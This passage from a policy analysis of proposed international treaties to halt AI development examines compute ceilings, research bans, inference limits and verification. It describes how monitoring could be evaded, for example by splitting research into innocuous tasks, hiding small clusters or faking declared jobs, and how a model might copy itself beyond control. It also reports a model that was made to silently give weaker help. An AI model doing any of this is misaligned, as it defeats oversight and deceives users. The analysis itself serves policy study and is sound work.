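A sudden discovery would shorten all of these periods. If a discovery at the start of a halt brought another 7.2-fold saving, as the transformer did, it would equal 1.8 years of ordinary progress at the threefold rate. A run at the ceiling would then match one of GPT-4's size after 11 months and one of Grok 4's size after 3.9 years. At the sixfold rate, those periods would be 7 months and 2.4 years. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps than about steady progress, because with steady progress governments would at least see that the agreement was becoming unstable.

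The figure of 7.2 may be too low for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. At a very small scale, comparable to a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. But when the researchers extrapolated their results to about 10^22 FLOP, the switch to the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 352. If a new discovery had the same effect at 10^24 FLOP, a training run at the ceiling would immediately be equivalent to one of 3.5×10^26 FLOP, not far short of the compute used to train Grok 4.

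This dependence on scale could also make a ceiling more effective. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers who are short of compute have no incentive to discover methods that mainly improve larger runs, and could not confirm that such methods work. But under a ceiling, every laboratory would want methods that get more out of a run of 10^24 FLOP, so the past preference for methods that suit larger runs may not predict what they would find.

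A ceiling might also slow research by making experiments harder. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many innovations in a catalogue of past ones would have fitted under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress", though caps 10 to 100 times below the compute used for frontier models in 2025 might have some effect. The Strict Threshold is even further below the compute used for Grok 4, but it limits each training run, whereas the study's caps limit a developer's total compute in a given period. A laboratory with enough chips could therefore run thousands of experiments without exceeding MIRI's ceiling. Barnett expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

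### What MIRI's draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to get there
- methods that spread training across many sites so that it could happen outside monitored facilities, or that developers design to evade the compute thresholds
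- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

The restrictions on chips are meant to keep the count of hardware accurate. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide. A new way of making chips could also let a country produce chips that no one is tracking.

Article VIII also applies to kinds of AI other than today's neural networks. Scher and colleagues fear that a different approach might need so little compute that a ceiling on it would be useless. They see a lot of room for improvement, because people learn from far less data than current models need.

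The draft exempts, and encourages, research on specific applications that doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

Within the coalition's technical body, a Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and give the division access to it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research. Each country in the agreement would send a representative to the division. Researchers could ask the division whether their work was restricted or propose rule changes.

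Governments would also have to stop people from helping with prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues make this clause broad because a project can cross borders. A company in one country might hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, and without the clause each government could say the research happened elsewhere.

Someone may also discover a forbidden method by accident during permitted work, so each government would need a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries. A developer who kept the discovery secret could not lawfully use it in a run above the Monitored Threshold, where inspectors accept only approved techniques. It could still be useful in smaller runs, which need no approval.

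The list of restricted research can change in the same way as the compute thresholds, so an emergency addition lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country can also veto a removal. Either government could therefore keep a harmless method on the list for years out of suspicion, or let an emergency restriction on a dangerous method lapse because it wanted to use that method.

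MIRI's researchers had earlier written a broader version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, as well as any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. The treaty's article on research has no exemption for specific applications. A council of 15 countries would decide on changes by majority vote, so no single government could block them.

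The newer text is less burdensome but also less effective against gradual progress. It restricts significant or dramatic improvements, while much of the yearly gain may come from small ones. Ten improvements that each make training 12 per cent more efficient would together make it about three times as efficient, though none of them looks dramatic alone. The division could classify small improvements as controlled and add up their effects, but Article VIII does not require it to.

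The article and its accompanying notes also differ on inference. Scher and colleagues write in the notes that the ban would have to cover better algorithms for running models, but the list in the article mentions only training methods. Negotiators would need to resolve this, because a better way of reasoning or searching for answers can make a model more capable without further training.

### Plans that leave human research alone

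The treaty that Miotti published in 2023 defines "algorithmic improvement" as any advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI, or that makes AI more capable. This definition is almost as broad as the restriction on algorithmic improvement in MIRI's earlier version. But Miotti's treaty neither forbids such advances nor requires researchers to report them. Governments would instead rely on their yearly reviews of the compute thresholds.

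To keep capability constant, they would have to divide the treaty's ban threshold by g every year. The threshold would fall from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in a little over six years at the threefold rate, and in under four at the sixfold rate. The treaty's lighter regulation now begins at 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in 17 hours. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters that fit in a single room. Lowering the threshold would therefore work for a few years at most, unless something else slowed research.

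*A Narrow Path* also lets people keep looking for better algorithms. Its condition "No AIs improving AIs" would stop the rate of progress from rising as AI takes over more of the work. It would do little to slow progress below the rate that human researchers achieved before AI could help them much, which Ho and colleagues measured in 2024.

When ControlAI presented the plan on an online forum in October 2024, one commenter said its primary weakness was that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily prevent algorithms from improving. The criticism is fair for a plan that aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The plan also limits general intelligence, and that limit would apply to a dangerous model however little compute its developer used. But regulators would have to find the model and recognise what it could do, and a compute ceiling is attractive mainly because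 it spares them that task.

### Whether a research ban could work

The most immediate difficulty is deciding what the ban covers. Applying Article VIII requires predicting what a piece of research will lead to, and researchers often do not know. The inventors of the transformer presented it in 2017 as a better method for machine translation. Under MIRI's draft, they could reasonably have claimed the exemption for specific applications, and a major advance would have been public before anyone thought to restrict it. The draft lets officials interpret the rules case by case and update them. That would help with follow-up work, but officials could not withdraw the original idea after thousands of people had read it.

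Scher and colleagues hope to do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that the restrictions might have to be somewhat broad within it. Researchers would lose much of their ordinary work. More efficient training also saves money and electricity, and it most helps groups such as universities and small companies that cannot afford large clusters. A ban on teaching and publishing would affect students as well as laboratories.

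A much smaller restriction has already provoked a strong reaction. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would silently give less effective help with some AI development work. The policy was connected with fears of recursive self-improvement, and the company expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of the model's traffic. Willison (2026), a software blogger, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and reported that Anthropic reversed the policy after widespread outrage from researchers. Some of the anger was about the secrecy, which a published list of restricted research would avoid. But a treaty would affect far more people, and they could not avoid it by switching to another company's model.

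Safety research presents a harder problem, because the halt is meant to give people time to learn how to control advanced AI. Some of this research changes how developers train general-purpose models, for instance to make them follow instructions more reliably, which usually also makes them more useful and capable. Article VIII does not mention safety research. Its general wording would allow work that does not improve capabilities, and much of the rest could fit in the controlled category, but scientists would then depend on officials from rival governments to let them continue. An explicit exemption would protect them better, although it would give companies a reason to describe ordinary capability research as safety work.

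Opponents can also argue that governments cannot stop ideas from spreading. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can produce the ideas that matter. They counted a total of 2,708 named contributors across the reports on six leading models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. After allowing for companies that don't publish names, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think a few hundred are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute.

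Given these numbers, governments could probably find the people who lead frontier projects, and interviews and whistleblowers could help reveal what they were doing. Barnett adds that a state would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But the relevant group is larger if the aim is to stop small improvements too. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different kind of AI.

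Researchers could also move to a country outside the agreement. Cutting off that country's supply of chips might not stop their work, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that rival states under American export controls probably already have enough hardware for current algorithmic research. A method discovered there could spread to everyone else. Barnett classes the failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

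A ban could still be worthwhile even if some research escaped it. Halving the pace of progress would double every period in the table, so at the rate Scher and colleagues use, a training run at the ceiling would take 11 years instead of 5.7 to equal one of Grok 4's size. To delay that for 20 years, the period that *A Narrow Path* aims for, algorithms could improve by no more than 36 per cent a year. A ban would have to eliminate more than 70 per cent of ordinary progress, even if there were no other jump like the transformer. That would be difficult, but most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Scher and colleagues would also begin with funding and publication, on which most researchers depend.

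Scher and colleagues also point to nuclear research. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information on making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, unless the government releases it. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry, as MIRI's draft allows specific applications. The courts never settled whether this secrecy violates free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

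The precedent shows that a democracy can restrict a field of research for decades. It is weaker evidence that secrecy alone would contain AI, because someone who learns how to build a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. AI similarly depends on chips, but better algorithms reduce the number needed, while no discovery about bomb design removes the need for fissile material. Encryption, which Scher and colleagues also cite, may be a closer match because it too is software. The United States restricted it as a military technology until 1996, but it still came into wide use.

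In a more encouraging case, biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning genes for toxins, because they were unsure that they could contain the results. AI researchers who share MIRI's fears might accept similar limits, but many do not share them, and their employers have a great deal of money at stake.

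All these methods of control depend on people doing the research. Governments can interview researchers, monitor where they work or pay them to do something else. A secret project also has to recruit them. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can automate the work, because a project could then make progress by running an existing model.

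## Rules for running models that can already do AI research

A compute ceiling does not restrict models that already exist when it takes effect, even those that can do AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments must also control inference once AI can substantially automate AI development, but their draft focuses on training.

Inference is hard to control partly because it needs little hardware. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it afterwards. MIRI's draft lets people keep 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and these may have up to 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory. The weights of a leading open model take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so they would fit.

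A rough calculation shows how much research that cluster could do. A model performs about two operations for each weight it uses to produce a token. If it uses 100 billion weights per token and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, one agent needs

2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP per second.

Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If inference runs at a tenth of that speed, the chips can run about 160 agents around the clock. The agents would have no chips left for experiments, so they would achieve far less than a laboratory, but no inspector would be monitoring them.

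MIRI's draft does forbid some of what these models might do. It requires governments to prevent prohibited research by "any entity", so a company could not avoid the ban by giving the work to AI agents. But violations would be hard to detect. Inspectors can look for training because it needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, whereas agents doing forbidden research use chips in the same way as agents doing customer service. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

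### Whether the models of late 2026 can do the research

Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer through inference. An agreement signed now would also have to cover newer models, and the evidence on whether they could do this is mixed.

Some evidence suggests that governments already need rules for inference. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but called that figure uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In November, OpenAI rated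 its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement, according to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist. This evidence is weaker because it is a secondhand report of a company's own rating.

Other evidence suggests that people still do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the main stages of training entirely on its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November that today's AI cannot build its successor without people, but may be able to in the near future. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, similarly expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

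The disagreement is partly about the word "substantially". AI can nearly double the pace of research while people remain indispensable. For a treaty, the more important question is what the models could do without human researchers, who could no longer legally help them once a halt began. METR's finding on autonomy suggests that the models would make little progress alone, so restrictions on people would still slow research. But a small secret team using these models could probably work faster than the same team could have two years ago.

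### What the texts say about running models

The proposals differ a great deal in how they would treat a model that already exists.

| Text | Rule that affects inference | Consequence for an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | Ban on possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP | Its owner must switch it off if it is above the limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | No AI may have a major role in improving AIs | It may run, but may not do AI research |
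| *Keep the Future Human* | Cap on running speed | It may do research below the cap |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States stop development of a model that safety institutes judge too risky | An older model could continue to do research |
| MIRI's draft | Ban on restricted research by anyone; power to limit chip speed or switch chips off | It may run, with limits on further training |
| Khanna's bill | Ban on models that recursively self-improve | Depends on how its owner uses it |
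| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on systems with certain abilities | Could be illegal if it has those abilities |

Miotti's treaty covers inference most explicitly, since it defines compute as the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. MIRI's draft has no list of permitted models and no fixed limit on how fast they may run. Its technical body could impose a speed limit on chips, but the stated purpose would be to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited work. If inspectors could not tell them apart, the chips would have to stay off, which would end any AI research running on them along with every other service.

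Some campaigners want limits on inference before any treaty exists. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, makes that demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

### Rules that do not require reading anyone's work

One option, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to use chips that run or train only models approved by an international authority. An inspector would only have to check which model was running, so users could keep their questions private. These chips would not run a secretly trained model, but people could still use an approved model for AI research. The authority would therefore have to reject models that are good at research, and these are likely to be the best at programming too.

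Businesses would also lose flexibility. Many of them adjust a model to their own data, which changes the weights, so each adjusted version might need approval. The authority would have considerable power over the industry. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's proposals, saying they gave officials a kill switch without explaining how to restrain those officials.

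Aguirre would limit computing speed instead, capping any AI system at 10^20 FLOP per second. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 H100s, so the cap corresponds to about 100,000. Under the assumptions used for the 16-chip cluster, that many chips could run a million agents, or 200 times the combined technical staff of the top AI companies by MIRI's estimate. To restrict a system to 5,000 agents, governments would have to set the cap at 5×10^17 FLOP per second. Aguirre's cap could still prevent the runaway superintelligence he most fears, but it would allow a lot of automated research.

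His limit on total compute might restrict research more. In the main text of the plan, the limit of 10^27 FLOP covers all the compute that contributes to a model's output, including both training and inference. A system running at the maximum speed would use up the allowance in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. If its training had already taken 5×10^26 FLOP, it could run for about two months. A group of agents that build on one another's results would share one allowance, while unrelated conversations with a chatbot would not. This would distinguish a large research project from a popular consumer service, although someone would have to trace which outputs depend on which. As with training data, a company could restart the count by having employees rework the agents' results.

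A fixed cap on speed would also become less strict over time. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of a token falls by 98 per cent a year, but the price of computation by only 30 per cent. If those figures are right, cheaper chips explain little of the fall in token prices. Some of the rest may come from lower profit margins or better use of hardware, but to the extent that models need fewer operations per token each year, the same cap would allow more agents.

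Governments could also restrict changes to old models. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would make it harder to turn a general model into a specialist in AI research. The limit would not affect models that are already good enough at AI research, or prevent people from giving old models better instructions and tools. Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting might make an old model much better at an important task, and they want the technical body to watch for this. But lowering the limits on training would not reverse such a discovery.

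The most drastic option is to withdraw the most capable models. If a company keeps its weights private, a government can order it to stop offering the model, and the public will lose access that day. Proving to a rival government that the company has deleted the model is much harder. Developers spread many copies across their chips during training and save earlier versions. Even with reliable logs of the whole process, someone might have extracted the weights from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the weights are already public, withdrawal can at most remove the model from law-abiding companies and large data centres.

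Amodei's proposed waiting period is milder. It would give people time to study a model before it helps build another, and a qualified agency could extend it. Without an extension, it would not cover models whose waiting period ended before a treaty began. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own 14-day version, so someone has to decide which research counts as safety work.

### Telling AI research from ordinary programming

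A ban on AI research workloads would target the danger most precisely, because people could keep using powerful models for everything else. AI companies already monitor conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is complete, and they do not know whether it would become less reliable as models improve.

AI research is harder to recognise than weapons research, where a question about making a virus more contagious stands out. A request to speed up a calculation, fix a program that runs out of memory or compare two sets of test results could come from a bank, a game studio or a laboratory building the next frontier model. Even a request to train a neural network is usually innocent. Hospitals, for example, train them to read scans. The same code can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner later does with it.

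Because forbidden requests would be rare, even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people. Anthropic expected its abandoned restriction on AI development work to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Suppose that share of requests is forbidden research, and a detector catches 95 per cent of it while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everything else. Out of a million requests:

- 300 are forbidden, and the detector flags 285 of them
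- 999,700 are innocent, and the detector flags about 9,997 of them

Only about one flagged request in 36 would be forbidden research, so if the provider refused them all, it would constantly deny programmers legitimate help. Investigating them all would require employees to read the private work of thousands of customers.

A developer who wanted to avoid detection could also divide a project into small tasks. One agent could speed up the program that loads data while another tested a formula, and neither request would reveal the project's purpose. A monitor would have to connect the developer's requests over weeks, perhaps across several accounts, to find the project. If the developer ran the model on its own chips, there would be no outside provider to monitor the requests.

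An effective ban would therefore require people or automated systems to examine a large share of the world's programming work, including trade secrets and military software. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see only what they need. That is easier to arrange when inspectors are checking whether chips are training a model than when they are checking why someone wrote a program. Aguirre would let inspectors see data on chip use but not the models or users' data, and he still expects privacy objections. *Astral Codex Ten* guesses that regulating AI chips might raise their price by only a few per cent, but also discusses how enforcement can be used to justify expanding government power more widely, as happened with drug laws. That risk would be greater for a rule on what people ask models to do than for one on how many chips they use.

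Safety research makes the boundary even harder to draw. Some researchers hope AI systems could solve the alignment problem during a short pause, which would require letting them do AI research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because early AGI might be misaligned itself or unable to solve the problem quickly. A government that disagreed would want an exemption for this research. Monitors would then face the same difficulty as officials applying a research ban, because safety and capability work overlap.

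Inspectors might do better to watch the experiments. Agents can propose ideas by writing text, but testing them usually takes many more chips. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* describes this dependence on compute for research, inference and training as a significant source of leverage. A treaty could limit the total compute that an organisation may use for experiments, whether people or agents design them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers checks on the models, code and data in large-scale development and deployment, but leaves out small violations. Such checks could therefore miss much of the research on a hidden 16-chip cluster.

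### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett's *The Closing Window* centres on these difficulties and examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they agreed that they should. The paper assumes a regime based on MIRI's draft, with a compute ceiling, monitored data centres, tracking of new chips, limits on research and international inspection. People could keep running existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

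Barnett defines that term broadly to include a model that could cause a catastrophe, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, and any model that someone could modify to do either. A model that is good at AI research would qualify even if it could not directly harm anyone. After METR's findings on Anthropic, it is no longer clear that every existing model falls outside the definition.

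Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken the regime and classifies them by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot find existing chips; they cannot track new ones | Chip owners evade monitoring |
| Training limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI or greater gains from inference | Training spread across small sites; failed research restrictions | |
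| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can operate alone | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats of enforcement are not credible |

All three developments involving dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse. Eight of the other 12 could lead directly to someone building such a model. These eight include hidden chips, better algorithms and a refusal to allow inspections. Barnett expects developers to be especially tempted to build models that can do AI research, because the danger is less obvious than with a model that could itself cause a disaster.

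If a developer built one anyway, Barnett would require at least monitoring of its inference and surveillance to stop anyone copying the weights. Governments would also have to find and monitor every small cluster that could run the model. Once the weights were public, stopping people from using them could be effectively impossible. A model that could obtain its own chips and copy itself would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a report from the research organisation RAND on countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a global internet shutdown, and warns that even these might fail.

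Nobody knows how to tell in advance when it will be too late to act. There is no agreed limit on untracked chips, and no test score shows that a model can drive AI research on its own. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips and requiring companies to report their progress in automating research. These steps would not commit anyone to a halt, and Barnett considers their cost relatively small.

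They would also remain useful if a model that can do AI research already existed. Governments might be unable to stop someone from running 160 agents on a hidden cluster, but a million agents would need about 100,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide.

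## How compliance would be checked

MIRI's draft proposes checking compliance by tracking AI chips and keeping in touch with the people who know how to improve AI. The chip tracking is mainly meant to detect large training runs. Automated research is harder to detect because a company can do much of it by running a model it already has.

### From the factory to the monitored site

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would start by monitoring the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. They would then follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly until the finished chips reached a declared site. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would have few places to watch, because two or three companies dominate production of the memory and probably only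 two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them. Inspectors cannot judge a chip's capabilities from the outside in this way, so they would need more access than the missile inspectors had.

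Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and register the location, type, number and connections of its chips. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if very fast links join them, or if their owner networks them to work on the same job. Three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would therefore have to be registered. To find clusters, authorities could use sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and interviews with technicians who build data centres.

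This works better for larger sites. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate large data centres within days or weeks, and think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The uncertainty around 1,000 chips matters for automated research because, at the earlier rough rate of ten agents per chip, that many could run 10,000 agents, twice MIRI's estimate of the technical staff at all the top AI companies. The agents would need more chips for their experiments, but a site that authorities might miss could still house a serious research effort.

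Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within about 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. An owner who wanted to move chips would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the coalition's technical body. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

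Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build their skills, but it would also give a government that wanted to hide smaller sites more time to do so.

### What the chips are doing

Once chips are at a monitored site, inspectors have to find out what the chips are running. The draft provides for people on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Nuclear oversight provides precedents for such close supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs more than 1,400 cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and every commercial nuclear plant in the United States has two resident inspectors.

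Operators would also declare the jobs their chips perform, and the technical body could run some of them again to see whether the results match. Suppose a share f of the declarations is false and inspectors repeat n jobs chosen at random. If a repeat always exposes a false declaration, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If inspectors repeated 300 of an operator's jobs, they would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it if it had lied about 1 per cent of its jobs, but only a 26 per cent chance if it had lied about 0.1 per cent. Repeating a job may also fail to expose a false declaration about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists the detection of code and data made to fool such tests as an unsolved research problem.

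A small share of unexplained computing matters at a large site. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the computing at a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1 per cent would equal the output of 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in 12 days.

Rerunning a job can confirm that a site ran an existing model, as its operator declared, but it cannot show whether the model was doing AI research. Someone would also have to examine the text the model produced, which raises the difficulties of monitoring inference again. Using slow cables between chips has a similar limitation, since it hinders large training runs but not research agents.

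Training between the two thresholds would get the closest scrutiny. Officials would approve the run and its methods beforehand and agree on which small changes the developer could make during training. The developer would report each change and hand over saved versions of the model on request. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices from the site.

Of the chip checks, these come closest to covering automated research. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest forbidden research, whether a person or an AI had invented it. The technical body could test the finished model, and Scher and colleagues suggest that reviewers could search the training data for signs that a developer was training the model to automate AI research. These checks would not cover runs below the Monitored Threshold, or models that existed before the agreement unless someone trained them further.

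Sites run by intelligence agencies and armed forces could have lighter access rules, with more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors. Without such rules, the United States and China might both refuse to sign. But a military data centre is a likely place for a secret government project, so the automated checks there would have to be especially good.

### Following a researcher

If a researcher had worked on training methods at an AI company before the agreement, a national agency would explain to them which topics were now restricted. American and Chinese officials could interview them about their work, and the technical body could keep a record of where they worked. If they joined a former AI laboratory, or a project that was hard to tell from forbidden research, auditors from both countries might already be there.

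Keeping track of researchers' jobs has a precedent. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell their skills. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a halt might need similar help.

The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct and protect them from pressure by foreign officials. But a researcher who knew about a secret state project would be unlikely to mention it in front of that state's officials. Confidential reporting channels would give them another way to disclose it.

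Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and the protection would cover contractors, suppliers, public officials and relatives as well as employees. Employers could not enforce non-disclosure agreements against whistleblowers, and governments would offer asylum and safe travel to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues added these clauses partly because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty does not protect informants from their own state. They also considered cash rewards, but warned that a government might see these as payments to its citizens for betraying it.

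The effect of such a scheme depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person on a forbidden project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 99 per cent, but with ten people it is under 10 per cent. Projects that chose loyal staff would keep their secrets better than this. Baker and colleagues also treat the value of whistleblowing as depending on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

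Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about automated research at an ordinary laboratory, because they know who chooses the experiments and what the agents do. An inspector cannot learn this by measuring power use. But if agents replaced most of the staff, few people would be left to report anything or be interviewed.

A tip could lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The host country would have to admit them within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

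The main weakness is that the council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns. A veto would also look suspicious, and Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do.

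### Audits, licences and evaluators

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies more on examining models. Scholefield and colleagues want public auditors to have more access to a model than ordinary users do. At the fullest level of access, auditors can inspect the model's weights and train it further to find out what abilities it could gain. To test whether it can automate research, they could give it real research tasks and see how far it gets without help. That would be much better evidence of its abilities than the number of chips used to train it.

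But testing what a model can do does not show how a company uses it. Baker and colleagues warn that tests of public AI products would miss activities inside a company, including unsafe research. The treaty's audits would avoid part of this problem because they take place during development, before release. Its governance audits could go further if auditors also asked employees how much of the research AI agents did.

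The treaty would require reports on how much compute cloud customers use. It also borrows Know-Your-Customer rules from banking, so a provider would have to identify each customer, the customer's staff and the intended use of the chips. A very large group of research agents would show up in the usage reports as clearly as a training run. The regulator would then have to ask what the chips had been doing. A developer with its own data centres might have to report its compute use itself.

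ControlAI's licensing system requires a plan before a large training run, and that plan could reveal that an older model was to write the training data or choose the experiments. For research without a large run, a regulator applying the rule in *A Narrow Path* against AIs improving AIs would have to check project records to find out whether people or AIs had made the important decisions. A licence application could describe those roles, but someone would still have to compare the description with daily practice.

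Al Ramiah and colleagues would rather make a forbidden run impossible than discover it afterwards. They compare the two approaches to withholding tax from wages and recovering it later through an audit. Their "pause button" would use chips with a built-in limit on operations, chips that need a licence to keep working, and clusters whose connections the owner cannot change. A registry and a record of each chip's owners would show where the hardware was, and auditors would review the logs.

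A limit on a chip's total operations would restrict research agents as well as training, since both use the same chips. It would not distinguish between the two, or between a hospital and a laboratory that used equal amounts of compute, unless the chip also recorded what it was running. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work by MIRI researchers and acknowledge that some, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready for use.

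In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could be better placed than any chip inspector to observe automated research. They might see which decisions people still made, whether agents were training their own successor, and whether progress was speeding up. METR's review of Anthropic gives an idea of what they could learn, since access to confidential research and staff let METR estimate how much AI had sped up the work.

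But the pledges come from two companies and do not bind any government. For a treaty, evaluators would need the right to stay if a company changed its mind, access to the most capable internal models, and permission to report their findings to other countries. They would still see only the projects inside the company that admitted them, and a hidden state laboratory would have no evaluators.

### What is ready and what still needs work

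Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, which they call layers because each could provide separate evidence of compliance. They based their judgements on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. RAND published the study as a working paper before formal peer review. The table adds what each method could reveal about a small group of research agents.

| Method | How ready it is | Small-scale automated research |
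|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Some versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them | Could track every use of a model, if the chips were secure |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Need development; some could fit existing chips | Could also reveal how people use a model |
| Sensors for power and similar signals, with repeated jobs | Need sensors, trusted computers and better tests | Too imprecise, since a small project could fall within the margin of error |
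| Whistleblower schemes | Could start soon, with no new technology | Unreliable when few people are involved |
| Interviews | Could start soon | Unreliable for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Already exists | Also unreliable, and hard for other countries to check |

The methods that governments could use soonest are poor at finding small automated projects. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible form of verification, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, special hardware. Customs records can show that a company imported 1,000 chips, but not whether AI agents are using them to design a better training method.

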